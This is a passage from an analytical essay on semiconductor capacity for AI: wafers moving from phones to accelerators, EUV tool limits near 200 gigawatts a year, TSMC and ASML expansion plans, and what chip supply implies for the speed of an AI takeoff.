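### When other users start to lose wafers

Displacement starts before AI reaches its maximum share. With steady growth, the number of wafers left for other users peaks when AI's share reaches:

Share at which displacement begins = ln g ÷ ln a

If AI wafers grow 2.2-fold a year and total output grows 1.5-fold, other users start to lose wafers once AI's share passes 51%. If total output grows only 1.2-fold, that happens at 23%. With AI starting at one third of wafers, other users would keep gaining for about a year in the first case but would lose wafers from the start in the second.

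The next table shows the slow case year by year from 2026. AI wafers grow 2.2-fold a year until they reach 90% of the total. Other users' wafers are indexed to 100 in the first year.

| Year | AI share | Growth of AI wafers | Other users' wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 33% | – | 100 |
| 2027 | 61% | 2.2× | 70 |
| 2028 | 90% | 1.8× | 22 |
| 2029 | 90% | 1.2× | 26 |

In this scenario, AI takes nearly four fifths of other users' wafers within two years, and its wafer growth falls from 2.2-fold to 1.2-fold over the same period. That is improbable because TSMC wants to keep Apple and its other steady customers and fears depending on AI demand. More likely, AI's growth will slow earlier and more gradually as the remaining wafers become harder to win, in which case the reserve will last beyond 2028.

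Scarce memory would have a similar effect. If it limited the growth of AI wafers to 1.5-fold a year, the reserve would last 4.5 years in the slow case instead of 1.6. The eventual gain would be the same, since raising AI's share from a third to 90% multiplies AI output by 2.7 however long it takes.

### From wafers to computing power

AI compute grows faster than AI wafers because chips improve. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Dividing 2.5 by the 2.16-fold growth in AI wafers suggests that compute per wafer rose about 16% a year.

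The true gain in compute per wafer was probably somewhat larger, because some 2025 wafers became chips that Nvidia did not sell that year. Epoch AI cites a report that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200 GPUs at the end of the year, plus 600,000 to 700,000 H20s left unsold because of export restrictions. At 41 working dies per wafer, as in the earlier example, these chips took about 33,000 wafers, or 9% of AI's total for 2025. Excluding them raises the gain to about 26%. A figure of 20% is therefore reasonable. It also fits the products of the time, because much of the advantage of Nvidia's B200 over the H100 came from using more silicon, with two dies per package instead of one.

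Multiplying the 2025 factors for total output (1.53), AI's higher share (1.41) and better chips (1.16) gives the measured 2.5-fold growth. Without the higher share, the result is 1.8-fold.

The next table shows how compute growth changes when AI's share of leading-edge capacity stops rising. AI wafers grow 2.2-fold a year until then and only as fast as total output afterward. Doubling times are in brackets.

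| Yearly gain in compute per wafer | While the share rises | Afterward, if total output grows 1.5× | Afterward, if it grows 1.2× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 2.6× (9 months) | 1.8× (14 months) | 1.4× (23 months) |
| 1.5× | 3.3× (7 months) | 2.25× (10 months) | 1.8× (14 months) |

The second row is possible for a year or two because compute per wafer rises in jumps. The largest recent jump came with the H100. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 2.7 times as many AI GPUs in the last quarter of 2023 as a year earlier, with 5.8 times the total computing power, so the average GPU was 2.2 times as powerful. Most of that gain was in compute per wafer, because the A100 and H100 each have one logic die of about the same size. The gain explains much of why additions of compute grew faster in 2023, when Epoch AI finds they grew roughly sixfold, than in the years since.

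Rubin has two large dies, like Blackwell, but is faster. If it replaces Blackwell over two years, compute per wafer should rise by 26% a year for 16-bit numbers and 87% a year for 4-bit numbers, not counting any difference in yield. That could make it hard to notice for a while that the reserve had run out, because AI compute would keep growing quickly even as AI's share of leading-edge capacity leveled off.

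Counts of operations miss some gains. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. A wafer of new chips has therefore become more valuable to companies that run agents than its raw computing power suggests. Chip counts are a poor guide to either measure. The same source reports that Google's partner Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the total computing power shipped doubled because the newer chips were more powerful.

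### Comparing the trend with TSMC's own figures

TSMC projects that demand for accelerator wafers will have risen 11-fold between 2022 and 2026, according to Reuters. That averages 1.8-fold a year, somewhat below the 2.2-fold growth of 2025. Both figures can be right if growth was slower in the early years, possibly because packaging was scarce.

TSMC's figure probably understates how fast AI moved into leading-edge capacity. In early 2022 Nvidia's main AI GPU was the A100, made on a 7 nm process, and Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold only about 6,000 H100s in the third quarter of that year. Accelerators therefore started from very few N5 wafers. If TSMC's figure covers all nodes, the rise on N5 and N3 alone was much more than 11-fold.

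By Epoch AI's measure, growth in AI compute may have slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant. One possible explanation is a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter. A lull is a better explanation than a lack of phone and PC capacity left to shift to AI, because AI's share of wafers was rising quickly at the time.

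An older Epoch AI estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year since 2022 measures the total stock of AI chips, while the 2.5-fold figure measures what is added each quarter. The stock responds more slowly, so the end of reallocation would show up in chip production well before it showed up in total AI compute. For example, if yearly additions had been growing 2.64-fold a year for a long time and then slowed abruptly to 1.44-fold, with no chips retired, the stock would still grow 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.7-fold in the second and 1.6-fold in the third.

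### Has the reserve already run out?

In March 2026, Patel said that phones and PCs had "no more capacity" to shift to AI. He was explaining what would limit AI compute by 2030, and he cited Nvidia having become the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix. But that same month Chiam and colleagues, writing for Patel's firm, said that smartphone capacity could ease the shortage of N3 wafers. Epoch AI estimates that 90% of leading-edge wafers still went to uses other than AI in 2025.

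Patel's evidence doesn't fully support his claim, because a company can be TSMC's largest customer and still use less than half of its capacity. By Epoch AI's count, Nvidia's GPUs used only 7.4% of N3 and N5 wafers in 2025. Nvidia also pays TSMC for packaging, so its share of TSMC's revenue is higher than its share of wafers.

The claim also conflicts with his firm's forecast, in which Chiam and colleagues expect AI's share of N3 to rise from just under 60% in 2026 to 86% in 2027. That would mean a great deal of capacity shifting to AI after Patel said none was left to move. In the same interview, Patel also expected Apple to reduce its N3 orders or move to N2 sooner, which would free wafers for AI.

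A more defensible claim is that wafers from smartphones can ease AI's supply constraint in 2026 but cannot sustain its growth to 2030. AI already gets about 1.1 million N3 wafers a year, and everyone else together gets about 0.8 million. Even if AI took all of the others' wafers, its N3 supply could not double again without more output. The gain over a single year is much smaller. Moving a quarter of the phone wafers would add about 10% to AI's N3 supply, while AI wafers as a whole have been doubling every year.

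Epoch AI's 10% figure is compatible with this, because it describes the year before most accelerators moved to N3 and covers N5 as well. Epoch AI warns that the other 90% includes untracked AI chips and errors in its estimates, so phones and PCs did not hold all of it. The HBM shortage made most of that capacity unusable for AI in 2025 anyway.

The capacity that could still move to AI was therefore large in 2025 and is now much smaller. Raising AI's share from 10% to 90% would have multiplied AI output by nine, equal to 2.4 years of growth at 2.5-fold a year. From a share of one third, the remaining gain is 2.7-fold, or about one year at that rate. On N3 alone, it is 1.5-fold, or a little over five months.

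## Where is the ceiling once consumer chips have given way?

If AI took every leading-edge wafer, the supply of AI chips could grow only as fast as total leading-edge production. Patel calculates that the world's EUV tools could make about 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year by about 2030, and the factories that chipmakers are likely to have by then could support roughly the same output. Two hundred gigawatts is ten times what American data centers are adding in 2026. AI's actual limit will be lower, because phones, PCs and other products will keep some of the capacity.

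### Factories for 2030 must be under construction by 2027

Chipmakers can't add machines without cleanrooms to put them in, and a new factory takes three to five years to reach full output. Patel says most data centers take less than a year to build, and Amazon has finished some in eight months. Demand for chips can therefore rise several years before new factories can meet it.

The 2026 shortage stems from investment decisions made earlier in the decade. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* points out that TSMC raised its capital spending sharply in 2021, then held it roughly flat and even cut it in 2023 and 2024, just as the release of ChatGPT led cloud companies to invest far more. TSMC's spending rose 37% to $41 billion in 2025, and its 2026 budget is $60 to $64 billion, according to Focus Taiwan.

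That money will take time to raise output. In January, when the 2026 budget was still $52 to 56 billion, C.C. Wei said it would add almost nothing to that year's output and only a little in 2027. He was aiming to increase supply in 2028 and 2029. Even with the shortest construction and ramp-up times, a factory must be under construction by 2027 to run at full output in 2030. Much of the ceiling for 2030 therefore depends on decisions TSMC has already made or will make within a year.

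### TSMC is building about 20 factories at once

Reuters reported in May that TSMC planned to build nine phases of wafer factories and packaging plants in 2026. A phase is a section of a large site with its own cleanroom. Five factories were due to start raising N2 output that year, according to TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion, targets record five-fab ramp in 2026* (2026). By October, TSMC had nearly 20 factories under construction, 13 in Taiwan and five or six abroad, 聯合新聞網 reported. It previously built only four or five at a time, according to SMM's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns*.

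The table shows the dates that TSMC gave in October for its new N3 factories, as reported in NOWnews' *台積電法說會重點一次看！* (2026).

| New N3 factory | Start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second factory | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, a further factory | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second factory | 2028 |

Most of this capacity will arrive between 2028 and 2030, as the factories ramp up. A third Arizona factory could start contributing in 2028 at the earliest. TSMC has sent a team to Texas to look at sites and is discussing a project there, Terafab, with Elon Musk's companies. Wei insists that TSMC would have to run any such factory itself.

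N2 capacity is growing faster than N3 capacity. TSMC's plan to expand N2 and A16 capacity by 70% a year from 2026 to 2028 would multiply it by 2.9 over two years. In October, Wei expected the N2 family's capacity to more than double in 2027 alone. Unless TSMC has also raised its 2028 target, growth would then slow to less than 45% that year.

TSMC does not publish the size of each factory, so these plans can't be added up into a growth rate for all leading-edge wafers, but its capital spending gives a rough guide. Epoch AI found in 2024 that TSMC's capital spending had grown 15% a year between 2014 and 2023, while its wafer capacity had grown 8%. From this, Epoch estimated that capacity could grow 27% a year if spending grew 50% a year. The midpoint of TSMC's 2026 budget is 51% above its 2025 spending. Analysts forecast spending of $75 to 90 billion in 2027, which would be somewhat slower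 growth, so a range of 20% to 27% a year for capacity is reasonable.

The world will make about 5 million leading-edge wafers in 2026. That total includes TSMC's 4.2 million on N3 and N5, perhaps 0.3 million on N2, and about half a million from other manufacturers. Growth of 20% to 27% a year would raise it to 10–13 million by 2030. A gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin systems takes about 61,000 leading-edge wafers, so the 2030 output would be enough for 170 to 210 gigawatts a year if AI used all of it. The same calculation gives about 80 gigawatts for 2026.

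### How many EUV tools does a gigawatt need?

New leading-edge factories also need EUV tools from ASML. Patel expects these tools to become the main limit on AI compute by 2028 or 2029, once chipmakers have had time to build more cleanrooms.

His calculation starts with the wafers needed for a gigawatt of Rubin systems: 55,000 on N3, 6,000 on N5 and 170,000 of DRAM. Each N3 wafer goes through an EUV tool 20 times, which makes 1.1 million exposures, where one exposure is one pass of a whole wafer. The N5 and DRAM wafers bring the total to about 2 million.

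Patel assumes that a tool exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time. In a year, it makes:

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours = about 590,000 exposures

Two million exposures therefore take 3.4 tools working for a year, which Patel rounds to 3.5. A factory with those tools can make another gigawatt of chips every year.

In March 2026, chipmakers had 250 to 300 EUV tools. Patel expected ASML to deliver about 70 more that year, 80 in 2027 and just over 100 a year by the end of the decade. That would bring the world total to about 700 by the end of 2030:

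700 tools ÷ 3.5 tools per gigawatt = 200 gigawatts a year

However, a tool that ASML ships in late 2030 can't make chips that year. ASML assembles and tests each tool in the Netherlands, then takes it apart, flies it to the customer and reassembles it, which Patel says takes many months. On his delivery figures, about 600 tools would be in place at the start of 2030, enough for some 170 gigawatts. The full 200 gigawatts is better read as a rate for 2031.

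### The ceiling falls with AI's share

Reaching the 200 gigawatts would require using every EUV tool in the world for AI systems and their memory, which Patel says won't happen. The next table shows lower shares of EUV tools and the factory estimate for 2030 if wafer output grows 20% a year.

| AI's share of capacity | Limit from EUV tools (GW a year) | Limit from factories (GW a year) |
|---|---|---|
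| 25% | 50 | 43 |
| One third | 67 | 57 |
| 50% | 100 | 85 |
| 90% | 180 | 153 |
| 100% | 200 | 170 |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wants to add a gigawatt a week by 2030, or 52 a year. Patel used the 25% figure to test this goal and found it compatible with the number of EUV tools. But the goal is for OpenAI alone. If AI as a whole received half of the world's EUV capacity, OpenAI would need about half of all AI chips. Patel thinks Anthropic and Google will want similar amounts, and he doubts that the supply chain can satisfy all of them.

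AI's share of EUV capacity can also differ from its share of logic wafers. DRAM makers use EUV tools too, and phones, PCs and ordinary servers still use most of the world's DRAM. If AI took over nearly all the logic wafers but a much smaller share of the memory, it would stay well below 180 gigawatts, because EUV tools in memory factories would still be making DRAM for other products.

### Testing the 200 gigawatts

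Patel's calculation uses round numbers and leaves out improvements to the tools. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results.

| Changed assumption | Ceiling if AI used every tool (GW a year) |
|---|---|
| None | 200 |
| Tools expose a quarter more wafers an hour | 250 |
| Each DRAM wafer needs eight exposures instead of about five | 160 |
| Half of all EUV tools are in memory factories | 170 |
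| ASML ships 65, 85 and 110 tools in 2026 to 2028, then 110 a year | 210–220 |
| ASML also grows 30% a year in 2029 and 2030 | 240–250 |

The figure of 75 wafers an hour is far below ASML's specifications. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) gives 230 wafers an hour for the current model, the NXE:3800E, and 260 for its successor, due in early 2027. If every tool averaged 230, the ceiling would be more than 600 gigawatts. But those ratings are for the newest machines in good conditions. Many of the machines in use are older and slower, and layers that need more light take longer to expose.

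Current production suggests Patel's figure is about right for the fleet as a whole. TSMC's 1.9 million N3 wafers in 2026 need 38 million exposures. Its 2.3 million N5 wafers need at most 46 million, if an N5 wafer has no more EUV layers than an N3 wafer. At 75 wafers an hour, this work would occupy up to 140 tools, about half the fleet. N2, DRAM, development work and other manufacturers could plausibly account for the rest. At 230 wafers an hour, TSMC could do the same work with fewer than 50 tools, and it would be hard to explain why chipmakers are so short of them.

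Average output per tool should rise as faster tools join the fleet. ASML plans to ship 30% more tools in 2027 than in 2026. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in July that the 2027 tools would add about 45% more wafer capacity than the 2026 tools because the newer models are more productive (Benzinga, *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026). ASML also sells upgrades for machines that customers already own, and it has demonstrated a 1,000-watt light source that should allow about 330 wafers an hour by 2031 (MarketBeat, *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). A 25% gain in average output across the fleet by 2030 is therefore plausible.

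Rising use of EUV in memory would lower the ceiling. In Patel's figures, DRAM accounts for about two fifths of the EUV exposures needed for a gigawatt, or roughly five for each of the 170,000 DRAM wafers. In July, ASML (2026) said that DRAM makers were replacing multi-patterning, in which older machines build up one layer in several steps, with a single EUV exposure. The change saves them money but takes up more EUV time. An increase from five exposures per wafer to eight would cancel the gain from faster tools. Future accelerators with more HBM would have a similar effect.

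The tools also have to be in the right factories, since TSMC can't use a machine in one of SK Hynix's memory plants. On Patel's figures, a gigawatt needs about two tools for logic and 1.4 for memory, so the best split is roughly 60% to 40%. ASML's sales of new systems were 51% logic and 49% memory in the second quarter, and 54% and 46% in the third. These figures cover all its lithography machines by value, so the split for EUV tools alone may differ. If the EUV fleet were divided equally, logic tools would run out first, at about 170 gigawatts.

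Together, these changes leave 200 gigawatts as a fair central estimate, with a plausible range from about 150 to 280.

### ASML is expanding faster than Patel expected

Patel doubted that ASML could grow much faster than he assumed, even though demand is strong. Each tool fires a laser at droplets of tin to make light, then directs the light with about 18 multilayer mirrors from the German company Zeiss. A defect in any layer can ruin the result. ASML's supply chain includes more than 10,000 companies, and some of the work requires specialists who take years to train.

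ASML has raised its plans several times since then. It shipped 44 standard EUV tools in 2025. In April 2026 it planned at least 60 for that year and 80 for 2027. By July it planned 65 for 2026 and about 85 for 2027, and was studying a further 30% increase, to 110 in 2028. ASML would then reach Patel's end-of-decade figure two years early. Its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said both increases would fit in the company's existing buildings.

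By October, Fouquet said, ASML's planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand, and the company was looking for ways to add more, especially from 2028 on, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). Some customers already wanted to order tools for 2029 and 2030. ASML began building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September, but it has not published higher output targets.

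The scarcity of tools that Patel expected for 2028 or 2029 may therefore begin earlier, although the eventual ceiling is somewhat higher than he thought. Extra deliveries near the end of the decade raise that ceiling only modestly, because they join a fleet of several hundred tools. In the table, 30% growth in both 2029 and 2030 would add more than 100 tools but raise the ceiling by only about 15%. According to ioplus' *The limits of innovation* (2026), a new generation of more productive machines is due in the early 2030s, which is too late to change the figures for 2030.

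### What could Samsung and Intel add?

Epoch AI assumes that TSMC has about 90% of the world's N3 and N5 capacity, which would mean TSMC's rivals start from a small base. If they doubled their output at comparable nodes, the extra half a million wafers a year would be enough for about 8 gigawatts of Rubin systems. The gain could be larger if accelerator designers committed to Samsung or Intel, but that would take years.

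ASML said in July that Intel was using High-NA EUV, a newer version of EUV lithography that prints finer patterns, to make some of its PC processors on its 18A process. Tom's Hardware reports that Intel plans to use High-NA with its next process, 14A, in 2028. Samsung plans to introduce it for DRAM that year and for logic later, while TSMC does not expect to use it until 2030 or 2031. High-NA tools could take over some work from standard EUV tools, but ASML was selling only about one a quarter in mid-2026.

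Stratechery argues that the larger benefit would come from competition. When TSMC builds cautiously, cloud companies lose out because they can't get enough chips. If TSMC feared losing those customers to Samsung or Intel, it would probably invest more, and the rivals' own factories would add capacity too.

Competition could speed up factory construction, but it would not directly raise the EUV ceiling. Patel's figure of 700 tools covers all manufacturers, so when ASML is sold out, a tool that goes to Intel or Samsung is one TSMC does not get. A larger number of committed buyers might still give ASML and its suppliers more confidence to expand.

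### What Epoch AI expected in 2024

In August 2024, Epoch AI examined whether the computing power used to train the largest AI models could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It looked at four possible limits: electricity, chips, training data and the delays caused by calculations that a very large model must do in sequence. It concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, some 10,000 times as many as for GPT-4, would probably be feasible. Electricity would be the first limit, and chip manufacturing the second.

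Epoch assumed that data center GPUs would use about 20% of leading-edge wafers and that total wafer production would grow by 5% to 20% a year. Packaging and HBM would limit GPU growth to between 30% and 100% a year. In Epoch's median projection, one training run could have the computing power of 100 million H100s (range: 20 million to 400 million), enough for 9 × 10²⁹ operations.

Epoch also considered a case in which TSMC devoted all its capacity at N5 and newer nodes to GPUs from 2024 on. The largest possible training run would then be up to ten times as large. Epoch thought GPUs might eventually dominate the leading edge, as Apple did when it took about 90% of TSMC's N3 output in 2023, but it left this case out of its main projection.

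Total output has since grown faster than Epoch expected, by about 53% in 2025 and about 22% in 2026, both above the top of its range. Epoch projected that the world would make a total of between 10 and 37 million leading-edge wafers by 2030. Production since the start of 2024 will have passed 11 million by the end of 2026, and if annual output then grows 20% a year, the total will reach about 41 million by the end of 2030. Accelerators use between a sixth and a little under 30% of N3 and N5 wafers in 2026, so they have probably reached or passed the assumed 20%.

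The chip constraint has also changed. In 2024, Epoch thought wafers were unlikely to be the main limit, because packaging and HBM were scarcer and GPUs used only a small share of leading-edge capacity. Packaging capacity has since grown several times over, and AI chips now use much of N3 capacity. Epoch's upper-bound case has therefore become a more useful guide to future production, at least for that node.

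### Would power or money bind first?

The order of constraints also seems to have changed since Epoch AI's 2024 projections. In January 2026, Wei said cloud companies had told him that they began planning their power supply five or six years earlier, and that silicon from TSMC was the bottleneck. He had also checked the supply of turbines, racks and cooling equipment himself and found no serious problem. Patel agrees that chips have become the tighter constraint. He estimates that American data centers are adding 20 gigawatts in 2026, whereas Epoch's central projection in 2024 was an increase of 50 gigawatts in total by 2030.

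Power would become a problem again if chip output came near its ceiling. American power plants produced 477 gigawatts on average in 2023. If factories made enough chips each year to draw 200 gigawatts, those chips would need that much power within two and a half years, though the demand would be spread across data centers in many countries. Between 2000 and 2010, the United States added about 25 gigawatts of gas plants a year. In 2024, Epoch put the wait for a grid connection at five years and the time to complete a transmission line at about ten. On-site gas or solar power can avoid some of these delays, but may also take three to five years to build on a large scale.

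The financial obstacle is larger. At Patel's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt, 50 gigawatts a year would cost $2.5 trillion and 200 gigawatts would cost $10 trillion, roughly a twelfth of the world's economic output. He estimates the four largest cloud companies and the rest of the supply chain are spending about $1 trillion in 2026. AI companies would also need enough revenue to pay for the chips they use. Patel estimates renting a gigawatt costs roughly $10 billion a year, so renting the 200 gigawatts of chips produced in one year at the ceiling would cost them about $2 trillion annually.

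According to Epoch, a gas plant costs about $0.9 billion per gigawatt, or $2.5 billion with carbon capture, which is only 2% to 5% of the cost of the data center it powers. Companies that can afford the chips can therefore afford the electricity, but they have to order generating equipment early enough to get it. Google, for example, has already paid deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029.

Money is therefore likely to stop growth before power does on the way to 200 gigawatts, unless AI revenue rises very quickly. At 50 gigawatts a year, it is less certain which would limit growth first. Spending would need to grow only 2.5-fold from its 2026 level, and slow grid connections could still delay particular sites. Chips will probably remain scarcer than either money or power until about 2028.

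## What does it imply for the speed of an AI takeoff?

Moving wafers from phones and PCs to AI could speed up an AI takeoff only if some were still left to move when the takeoff began. In 2025, moving them could have multiplied AI chip output ninefold, given enough memory, but on N3 it can now increase output by only about half. A takeoff near the end of the decade would probably get little help from this shift, though a takeoff driven by better software might not need many new chips.

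### What takeoff speed measures

A takeoff is the period in which AI systems approach and then surpass human abilities. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) mostly measures its speed as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Each task is weighted by what people earned from it in 2020. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, his central result is about three years, with significantly superhuman AI within another year.

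Davidson thinks a faster takeoff would leave less time to notice warning signs and to do safety research on systems similar to the dangerous ones. It would also leave less time for AI progress to spread around the world, so power could become more concentrated. He separates AI's capabilities from its effects on the economy, which regulation and slow adoption could delay. Chip supply affects capabilities most directly.

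Chips are part of his definition, because AI can automate a task only if there is enough computing power to replace everyone who does it. Chips would matter even more if AI systems took over AI research, because each AI researcher would be a copy of a model running on chips and would need more chips to test its ideas. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid progress, Dean (2025) expects the leading company to run about a million copies in late 2027 at 50 times human thinking speed. Running them would take 6% of the company's computing power, while research experiments would take about 35%.

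### Why existing factories matter in a short takeoff

In a three-year takeoff, a factory begun on the first day would reach full output when the takeoff ends or up to two years later. Advanced AI might not shorten that wait much. *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that even humanoid robots would raise annual growth in advanced chip output only from 14% to 17–18% over the next two to three years. Its author spent more than three years deploying AI in chip factories but calls the figure a guess.

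When a phone maker gives up wafer capacity, that capacity can produce finished accelerators in about half a year. Those chips could be in use for most of a three-year takeoff, but only for the second half of a one-year takeoff. A new accelerator design takes more than a year, so the main way to get many more chips in time is to switch existing production lines to existing accelerator designs.

Davidson looked at munitions production in the Second World War as a historical parallel. Most of the countries he considered increased output by 20% to 45% a year, partly by refitting factories that had made other things. He thought refitting would not be possible for cutting-edge chips. That is largely right for factories that make older chips, but a line that already makes N3 phone processors needs only new masks to make N3 accelerators.

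### How Davidson models chip supply

Davidson estimates how fast chip production could grow after "wake up", when governments, militaries and technology companies recognise AI's economic potential. His central estimate is a continuous growth rate of 22%, which compounds to about 25% a year. He averaged rough ranges based on TSMC's revenue growth, wartime munitions and the time it takes to build a factory. He would be surprised by a continuous rate below 10% or above 40%.

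The market for AI chips was already growing at about 30% when he wrote. He gave that figure no weight because AI chips were probably displacing other chips rather than adding to total capacity. Ignoring it makes sense for estimating total output, but leaves out the extra growth AI gets while its share is rising.

His model does include a different kind of reallocation, in which the largest training run can take a bigger fraction of the world's existing computing power. He thinks there will be room for that fraction to grow tenfold to thousandfold when takeoff begins. His median case counts only separate graphics processors, such as those in data centers and gaming PCs. He expects these to take a larger share of factory output before wake-up, but his model has no separate term for wafers moving from phones to AI after wake-up.

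Davidson's figure of 25% annual growth fits recent data on total output better than data on AI chips. Production of N3 and N5 wafers grew about 53% in 2025 and 22% in 2026, but the number of AI wafers grew 2.2-fold in 2025 and between 1.8-fold and 3.1-fold in 2026. Raising AI's share from a third to 90% would increase AI output as much as four and a half years of growth at Davidson's rate. His assumption will become more accurate as less non-AI capacity remains to be moved to AI.

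### How AI 2027 models it

Dean estimated that AI accelerators used at most 3% of TSMC's N5 and N3 production in 2023, when those lines sometimes ran at only 70% of capacity. Even if AI chip production doubled every year, he expected it to need no more than about 40% of capacity by 2027, so he thought wafers were very unlikely to limit AI before 2028. He expected packaging and HBM to hold growth in chip production to 1.65-fold a year, and wafers to slow it to about 1.25-fold after 2027.

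AI's share has so far risen roughly as he allowed for. If it doubled once more from its 2026 level, accelerators would use between about 33% and 56% of N3 and N5 wafers in 2027.

However, wafers became scarce much earlier than Dean expected. By March 2026, Chiam and colleagues considered logic wafers the main limit on AI. Dean treated the capacity AI did not use as available, but other customers had already claimed it. Combining N3 and N5 also hid the pressure on N3 as most new accelerators moved to it at once. Packaging was less of a surprise. Dean expected capacity to double each year before allowing for more difficult processes, and TSMC forecasts CoWoS growth of more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, according to The Standard's *TSMC says global chip market to hit US15 trillion by 2030*.

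Two of Dean's other errors partly offset each other. The number of AI wafers grew faster in 2025 than he forecast, but chips improved by less than the 1.35-fold a year he expected. He expected the combined computing power of new AI chips to grow 2.2-fold that year, a little less than the 2.5-fold a year that Epoch AI finds for quarterly additions since 2024. Epoch's 3.3-fold figure is for the total stock since 2022.

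His slowdown after 2027 still looks reasonable, because growth of 25% a year is within the 20% to 27% that TSMC's spending plans suggest for total capacity. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* also includes a slowdown. It projects that AI computing capacity will grow roughly 50% to 70% a year, from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 by 2031.

### Output and installed stock

AI companies work with their whole installed stock of chips, not just the ones made this year. If no chips retire, the stock's growth in a year is:

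Growth of stock = chips added during the year ÷ stock at the start of the year

Suppose the stock of AI compute equals 1.5 years of current output. If output stays constant, the stock grows by 1 ÷ 1.5, or 67%, in the next year. If AI's share of wafers rises from 60% to 90%, output rises by half and the stock grows by 1.5 ÷ 1.5, or 100%. But the extra accelerators would take half a year to arrive, so growth in the first year would be about 83%.

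A ratio of 1.5 is realistic while output is growing quickly. Dean's forecast implies a stock of about 1.6 years of output at the end of 2025. Davidson assumed two years, and with that ratio the same surge raises growth from 50% to 75%. If output has grown by a factor of g each year for a long time, the stock equals g ÷ (g − 1) years of output. That is 1.7 years if output grows 2.5-fold a year, but 3.5 years if it grows 1.4-fold. A surge after a long period of slow growth would therefore change the stock less. Davidson includes this lag in his full model and finds that it makes takeoff slightly slower.

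The effect of a surge depends even more on AI's starting share. The next table holds total wafer output and chip designs constant and ignores manufacturing delays. In one case, AI's share of wafers rises immediately from 60% to 90%. In the other, it starts at 10% and doubles each year until it reaches 80%. The table measures the stock in years of AI output at the starting rate.

| | No reallocation | From 60% to 90% | From 10% to 80% |
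|---|---|---|---|
| Stock at the start | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| After one year | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| After two years | 3.5 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| After three years | 4.5 | 6.0 | 15.5 |
| Growth over three years | 3× | 4× | 10× |

If AI starts with 60% of leading-edge chip capacity, it ends up with a third more chips than it would have had without reallocation. If it starts with 10%, it ends up with more than three times as many, and its stock is still doubling in the third year. The shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) ruled out such a surge in 2025.

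Forecasts can also seem to conflict when one gives annual output and another gives a cumulative total. Europe 2031 forecasts that the world's EUV machines could in theory produce 780 to 870 gigawatts of AI compute from 2026 onward. That total covers several years of production, so it is consistent with Patel's ceiling of about 200 gigawatts a year by around 2030.

A single company can also increase its compute by taking over chips that other AI users have. In Dean's illustration, OpenAI uses 20% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2027, up from 5% three years earlier. If it then rented all the rest, its supply would grow fivefold without any new wafers. That would concentrate AI research in one company but not raise the world's total AI compute.

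### Would better software need more chips?

Forethought, the Oxford research institute where Davidson later worked, distinguishes three feedback loops in an intelligence explosion. AI could improve its own software, design better chips, or help produce more chips. Reallocation doesn't depend on any of these, because AI companies can buy a larger share of wafers without AI's help.

Reallocating chip capacity to AI might hardly matter in a takeoff driven by software. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports Davidson's March 2025 estimate that feedback from AI research would most likely compress three years of AI progress into one year, and possibly as many as ten years. Each year, better algorithms have more than tripled the number of AI models that a given number of chips can run. Three years of such gains would be worth at least a 27-fold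 increase in chips, compared with a 1.5-fold increase from raising AI's share of wafers from 60% to 90%. AI's share of wafers can't be used to test Davidson's estimate, because the gains come from using existing chips better.

It is uncertain whether the software loop is strong enough to cause a takeoff. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in human labor, computing power or other outside inputs. Their condition is:

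Return to research × effect of better AI on research × effect of better algorithms on AI > 1

The first term is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Both have roughly tripled every year, so the ratio is about 1. For the last term, Cunningham and colleagues measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. A 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index, so the term is 6.5.

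The middle term must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional point on the index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the gain has been around 9% since coding agents appeared. That gives a product of about 0.6, below the 1 needed for the loop to sustain acceleration, although the loop appears to be getting stronger. The 9% is a rough estimate based on reported productivity gains among AI engineers, and a moderate error could mean the product is above 1.

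Even a loop this weak would amplify an increase in chips. Cunningham and colleagues treat training compute and algorithmic efficiency as interchangeable, so 1% more compute improves AI as much as 1% more efficient algorithms. With a product of 0.6, the improved AI then makes algorithms another 0.6% more efficient, which leads to a further 0.36%, and so on. Including the original 1%, the total approaches 1% ÷ (1 − 0.6), or 2.5%. By the same reasoning, a lasting doubling of training compute would eventually improve AI as much as a five- to sixfold increase would without the loop. The full effect would take time to appear, and it would be smaller if research ran into other limits.

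Their condition for self-sustaining progress holds the chip supply constant, so moving wafers from phones and PCs to AI cannot by itself make progress self-sustaining. The shift could still cause a burst of progress that looks self-sustaining until AI's share of wafers stops rising.

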